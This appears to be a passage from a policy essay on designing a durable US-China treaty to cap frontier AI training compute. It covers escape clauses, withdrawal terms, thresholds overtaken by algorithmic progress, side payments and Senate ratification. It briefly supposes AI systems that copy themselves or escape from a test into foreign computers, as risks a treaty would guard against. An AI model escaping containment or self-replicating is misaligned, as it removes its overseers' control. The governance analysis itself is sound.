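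There is also a small sign of the learning Habermas hoped for. The promise about human control began under Biden, and Trump, who rejected most of Biden's AI policy, later claimed a broader version of it as an achievement. Habermas expected governments to support rules only in words at first. As a next step, he would need to see one government quote the promise against the other, and the other respond by referring to the promise instead of making a threat.

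The incident channel could provide a better test than any of these statements. Realists would be surprised if either government used it to report a dangerous failure that the other would not have discovered, especially if the report revealed how advanced its own models were. Institutionalists would struggle to explain it if two governments that feared the same accidents left the channel unused through several of them. If Beijing closed the channel during a quarrel over Taiwan, as it suspended the talks on safety at sea in 2022, that would suggest neither a common danger nor regular contact was enough to protect even the shallowest kind of agreement.

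## How an AI agreement could be designed to last

Governments' interests will change after they sign an agreement, but its terms affect whether it survives. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states choose an institution's features deliberately, to deal with problems such as cheating, disputes over who gains most and uncertainty about the future. Kenneth Abbott and Snidal give a similar explanation of the choice between binding and non-binding rules in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000).

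### Five choices

A wide scope can make a deal easier to reach, because a state that loses on one subject can gain on another. For states without common values, the extra subjects need to be things they can trade, such as chips, minerals and tariffs, because a subject like censorship would only give them more to disagree about. Wagman would leave out censorship, surveillance, privacy and military use, and start with harms that neither government wants, such as AI that copies itself or helps someone make a biological weapon. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, would also limit an international threshold to four extreme risks.

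Koremenos and colleagues expect states to keep a group small when cheating is the main problem, because members can then deny its benefits to anyone who doesn't comply. They expect a larger group when the main problem is dividing the gains, since more members can make more trades. AI raises both problems. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry objected to dividing countries along ideological lines, but the partners include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as well as Japan and Britain, so they seem to share a place in the supply chain more than an ideology. Such a group can act against chip smuggling, but it can't limit which AI models China trains.

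As the dispute over the propaganda office showed, rivals need more exact wording than friends do. Abbott and Snidal call law hard when its duties are binding and precise and an outside body has authority to interpret them. Softer law is quicker to negotiate and leaves governments freer, but it can commit its signatories to very little. In the accord that President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed in September 2026, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. As Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out, nobody could prove that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

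Rivals can still write precise terms into a non-binding agreement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the US–China incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes each side more transparent to the other. The two governments could agree to call each other within 24 hours if a model escapes from a test into foreign computers. This agreement would not need a US Senate vote, and both governments would know what counted as a breach.

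Koremenos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flexibility. An escape clause lets a state suspend a duty in an emergency, while a review or an expiry date lets the parties change the agreement itself. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, partly because countries such as West Germany and Italy were unwilling to commit permanently, and its members made it permanent in 1995. Escape clauses are riskier between rivals, because each will doubt that the other's emergency is real. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that a state should therefore face a penalty for using one. Under an AI agreement, for example, a state that exceeded a training limit in an emergency might have to let its rival exceed it by the same amount.

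If a treaty has no exit clause, its parties generally stay bound under the United Nations convention on treaties unless they all agree otherwise. A fundamental change that nobody foresaw can also release them. Finke thinks this might happen if a country outside an AI agreement got a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

A right to leave does less damage than one might expect. A state that leaves openly can't expect to race alone for long, so in the earlier payoffs it would give up 3 a year for something close to 1. It would leave only if an open race had become more attractive than the limit, and if it were forbidden to leave at that point, it would be tempted to cheat secretly. A notice period gives the other side time to respond, as long as the limit and the inspections continue until the period ends.

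### The drafts compared

Scher and colleagues and Finke both rely on limiting the computation used to train a model. They measure it in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Clause | Scher and colleagues (2025) | Finke (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | No training above 10²⁴ operations, approval and monitoring above 10²², and restrictions on research towards superintelligence | Computation per training run, at a level the parties choose |
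| Members at the start | The United States and China, with nearly all other states to follow | NATO's members and China |
| Who decides | An executive council of the United States and China | The parties, after a new organisation makes proposals |
| How terms change | The thresholds can change after the agreement takes effect | The organisation has five years to propose conditions for raising the limit |
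| If members disagree | The halt continues until superintelligence can be developed safely, possibly for decades | They extend the agreement by two years or let it end |
| Leaving | A leaver would probably face the chip controls and sanctions that apply to outsiders | Four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Process rules like these should go out of date more slowly than a limit on the number of operations, because auditors can examine a method that nobody foresaw. But two governments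 can argue about whether an audit was good enough, and a count of operations leaves less room for dispute.

The two compute drafts differ most in what happens when the United States and China can't agree on new terms. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to race can reject every proposal until the agreement expires. The known end date is also a problem, because cooperation breaks down in RAND's model when both sides know which round is the last. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the final months preparing for a burst of training. Under the plan of Scher and colleagues, the halt stays in place, so a government that wants to race has to persuade the other or leave. This plan is more stable once both have signed, but governments will be more reluctant to sign an agreement that might last for decades.

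Finke leaves the conditions for raising the limit until later because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. If the limit rose after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. If a council of experts decided when to raise it, a government might disagree with the council about how to weigh unemployment against the risk of extinction. The delay is reasonable, but five years is a long time to leave the most disputed clause unwritten.

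The four-month notice period reflects how fast a country outside the agreement might build a frontier data centre. It is fairly short, since only about 28% of the 86 agreements in a sample by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau had shorter ones. The notice period also gives the other members little protection, because a state could finish a new data centre before announcing that it was leaving. The parties would therefore need to declare construction as well as training.

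Finke would ban withdrawal if no outsider could build frontier AI, and he cites the relative success of the 1922 naval treaty in support. But members could leave that treaty after about 14 years if they gave two years' notice, and Japan did. The treaty is therefore better evidence for delaying withdrawal than for banning it. Another option is to prevent a state at war from completing its withdrawal until the war ends, as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does. However, no nuclear power has joined that treaty, so nobody knows whether the clause would stop a strong state from leaving during a war.

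### A limit that algorithms overtake

Suppose that the United States and China adopt the limit of 10²⁴ operations, and that a dangerous system would currently take 10²⁵ to train, which gives them a tenfold safety margin. Suppose also that better algorithms then reduce the computation needed by two-thirds every year. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a similar rate for language models, with the requirement halving about every eight months.

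The table compares a fixed limit with one that halves every year. A margin below 1 means a state can legally train the dangerous system.

| Years after signing | Operations a dangerous system needs | Margin with a fixed limit | Margin if the limit halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁴ | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.37 × 10²⁴ | 0.37 | 3.0 |
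| 5 | 0.041 × 10²⁴ | 0.04 | 1.3 |

The fixed limit stops working after about 2.1 years, well before Finke's five-year term ends, although both states comply throughout. The falling limit lasts about 5.7 years, more than twice as long, even though it falls more slowly than the requirement does.

To keep the full tenfold margin for five years, the states would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ operations. The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't require monitoring or approval for runs that small, so inspectors would have to start watching universities and small companies. This is why the draft also restricts research on algorithms. But a few people with few chips can do this research, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it.

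*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends using a threshold only to trigger closer scrutiny. Wagman's warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, could guide that scrutiny. These signs depend less on the number of operations, but inspectors would need far more access to laboratories to see them. A falling compute limit combined with a few warning signs would probably last longer than either alone.

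The parties also need a way to revise the agreement's limits. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large majority can tighten existing limits for every member without new ratification. In a two-state agreement, neither side can outvote the other, so the rule for what happens when they disagree matters more. If the limit stays the same by default, the state that wants it looser can block any tightening, whereas if the limit falls automatically, both states must agree to stop it. They may find it easier to accept an automatic rule at the start, when neither knows who will benefit from it later.

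### Paying the side that expects to win

Revising the limit isn't enough if one state would do better in an open race. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be what the two states get each year under the limit, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ what they would get if both raced. The second state can pay the first an amount *s* to stay. The first will stay if *R*₁ + *s* ≥ *P*₁, and the second if *R*₂ − *s* ≥ *P*₂. A payment that satisfies both exists only if

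*R*₁ + *R*₂ ≥ *P*₁ + *P*₂.

Suppose the United States would get 2 under the limit and 3 in a race, because it is ahead, while China would get 4 under the limit and 1 in a race. Any payment from China to the United States between 1 and 3 keeps both in the agreement. If they settle on 1.5 and the American lead then grows, so that a race would be worth 4 to the United States, the payment is too small. Raising it to 2 would save the agreement. If a race becomes worth more than 5 to the United States, no payment would keep both countries in.

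An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI lasts only while the two states together gain more from the limit than from racing. A larger shared danger helps because it lowers what both would get from a race. Any compensation China gives the United States for accepting the limit also has to be adjustable. It could be money, guaranteed supplies of rare earths, or a trade concession. Yearly instalments are safer than a single transfer because China could stop them if the United States left.

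If trade and the training limit are linked, a dispute over soybeans could interrupt the limit. A panel that could adjust the trade terms while the limit stayed in force would reduce that risk. Linking them would also require Chinese leaders to explain why they were paying a richer rival not to endanger everyone.

A payment doesn't remove a weaker state's fear of what the leading state will do with its AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, and so give them less reason to take extreme preventive action. Lawfare published a more ambitious proposal for the two powers to run the world's best AI laboratory together and obtain transformative systems at the same time. This would deal with Fearon's problem of shifting power better than a limit would, because neither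 would gain on the other. But both would have to put their best researchers and secrets in one place, and they don't yet have a working incident channel.

### The votes each government needs at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreigners and also with their own legislators, companies and officials. A country's win-set is the set of agreements its domestic players would accept. A deal is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap.

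In the example above, payments between 1 and 3 left both countries better off. If the US Senate approved nothing below 2 and China's leadership nothing above 2.5, the range would shrink to half a point. If the Senate insisted on at least 3.5, there would be no deal. A small win-set can also help in bargaining, because American negotiators can truthfully say that the Senate won't accept less.

An American treaty needs votes from two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all attend. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won 56 Senate seats in November 2026, so they would need at least 11 Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favour. Public opinion is a smaller obstacle. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But Congress can't make a president negotiate,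 and Trump opposes binding rules. A president can sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

Wiblin, who supports stronger rules, thinks tighter export controls would strengthen the American position in treaty talks. That would be true if the president could relax the controls in return for Chinese concessions. If Congress made them permanent, American negotiators would have less to offer.

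Putnam also distinguished a government that breaks its word deliberately from one that can't deliver what it promised. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has a settled system for governing frontier AI as a national-security technology. In China, according to Delo, many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that can't demand access to companies' most advanced models. Officials from two agencies have begun talking to the laboratories about limits on the release of such models.

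An article for the National Institute for Public Policy argues that a treaty would bind the United States and China unequally, because American courts would enforce it against American companies while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. This asymmetry is real, and it is a reason to rely on inspections of data centres rather than on courts. American law also currently gives courts little to enforce. Each country could pass the laws it needs before the agreement takes effect, so that neither has to trust the other to pass them later.

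### Companies and countries outside the deal

A treaty between states binds AI companies only through national law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty under which companies would need to pass audits of their models, security and management before training above a compute threshold. A network of national safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt a project. Companies would have a clear procedure to follow, but also a strong interest in who staffs the institutes. The agreement could also become less stable if companies could move their training abroad, so the parties would have to control where chips go as well as who uses them.

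Other governments could also influence AI safety. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union to admit AI companies to their markets only if the companies' models pass safety tests. This could work without the United States or China, because companies want access to these markets. It would have less effect on a model that a company or an army kept for its own use.

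Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use frontier models without producing them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. These countries would gain from a limit that made AI safer, but would lose if it also kept them from using AI in hospitals and schools, or from ever building their own.

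Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips to persuade countries to join. An international agency would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips. But Belfield combines this with an AI partnership among American allies, and China would be unlikely to deny chips to other countries so that a US-led group could develop the most powerful systems.

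Access to chips or models attracts members only if outsiders don't already have it. Suppose a country would gain 3 from access and give up 1 by admitting inspectors. It joins if membership is the only way to get access, but not if it can buy the same chips on the open market. The need to exclude outsiders can make the offer unfair. If the two powers cut off chips that the country could already buy, then offer them back in return for inspections, the country is better off joining than staying out but worse off than before. The powers are sharing the benefits if they offer the country more than it had.

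### Whether two powers can bargain fairly

A training limit agreed between the United States and China could meet Habermas's conditions for those two countries. Both could prefer it to a race, inspections could prevent free riding, and an adjustable payment could keep either from contributing more than it gains. Each can also put pressure on the other, the United States through chips and China through rare earths, though not equally.

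The two powers can't meet his wider requirement, that every affected interest has a fair chance of prevailing, without giving other countries a say. How serious this is depends on what the bargain does to outsiders. If the two powers limit only their own laboratories, other countries get a safer world without giving anything up and have little to complain about. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further and would also apply to countries that refuse to join. Two governments that no other country chose would then decide who may train AI. They could answer that a catastrophe would kill people in every country, but that argument supports having a limit without showing that the two of them should set it alone.

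Wider membership would slow the first agreement. All 193 United Nations members took part in the first session of the Global Dialogue in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), but the United States and China disagree about the United Nations as a forum. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts that at the Security Council in September 2025, an American official rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported multilateral oversight. China may sincerely want this oversight, or it may expect more votes at the United Nations than the United States would get.

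Benefit-sharing would slow the agreement less, and could make it more stable by giving countries a reason not to host companies that want to escape the limit. Its effect depends on what the two powers share. Giving away the trained models would spread the danger the limit is meant to contain. Remote access to models that have passed safety tests would give poorer countries most of the practical benefit, and providers could cut off misuse. But those countries would then depend on providers in two states that have both used trade to coerce other countries, so the agreement would have to specify who may suspend access and on what grounds.

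Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude that it is too early to know whether non-proliferation, a regime based on verification or an international monopoly is the most feasible way to govern AI. The United States and China need not settle that before they start. They could limit their own laboratories first and publish the terms on which others may join, including guaranteed access and a vote on future thresholds. Raising the limit could require the consent of both powers and of a majority of the other members. Each power would keep a veto, but the two could not decide on their own to take more risk on everyone else's behalf. Both might dislike that clause, but without it the other members would have little reason to regard the limit as theirs.
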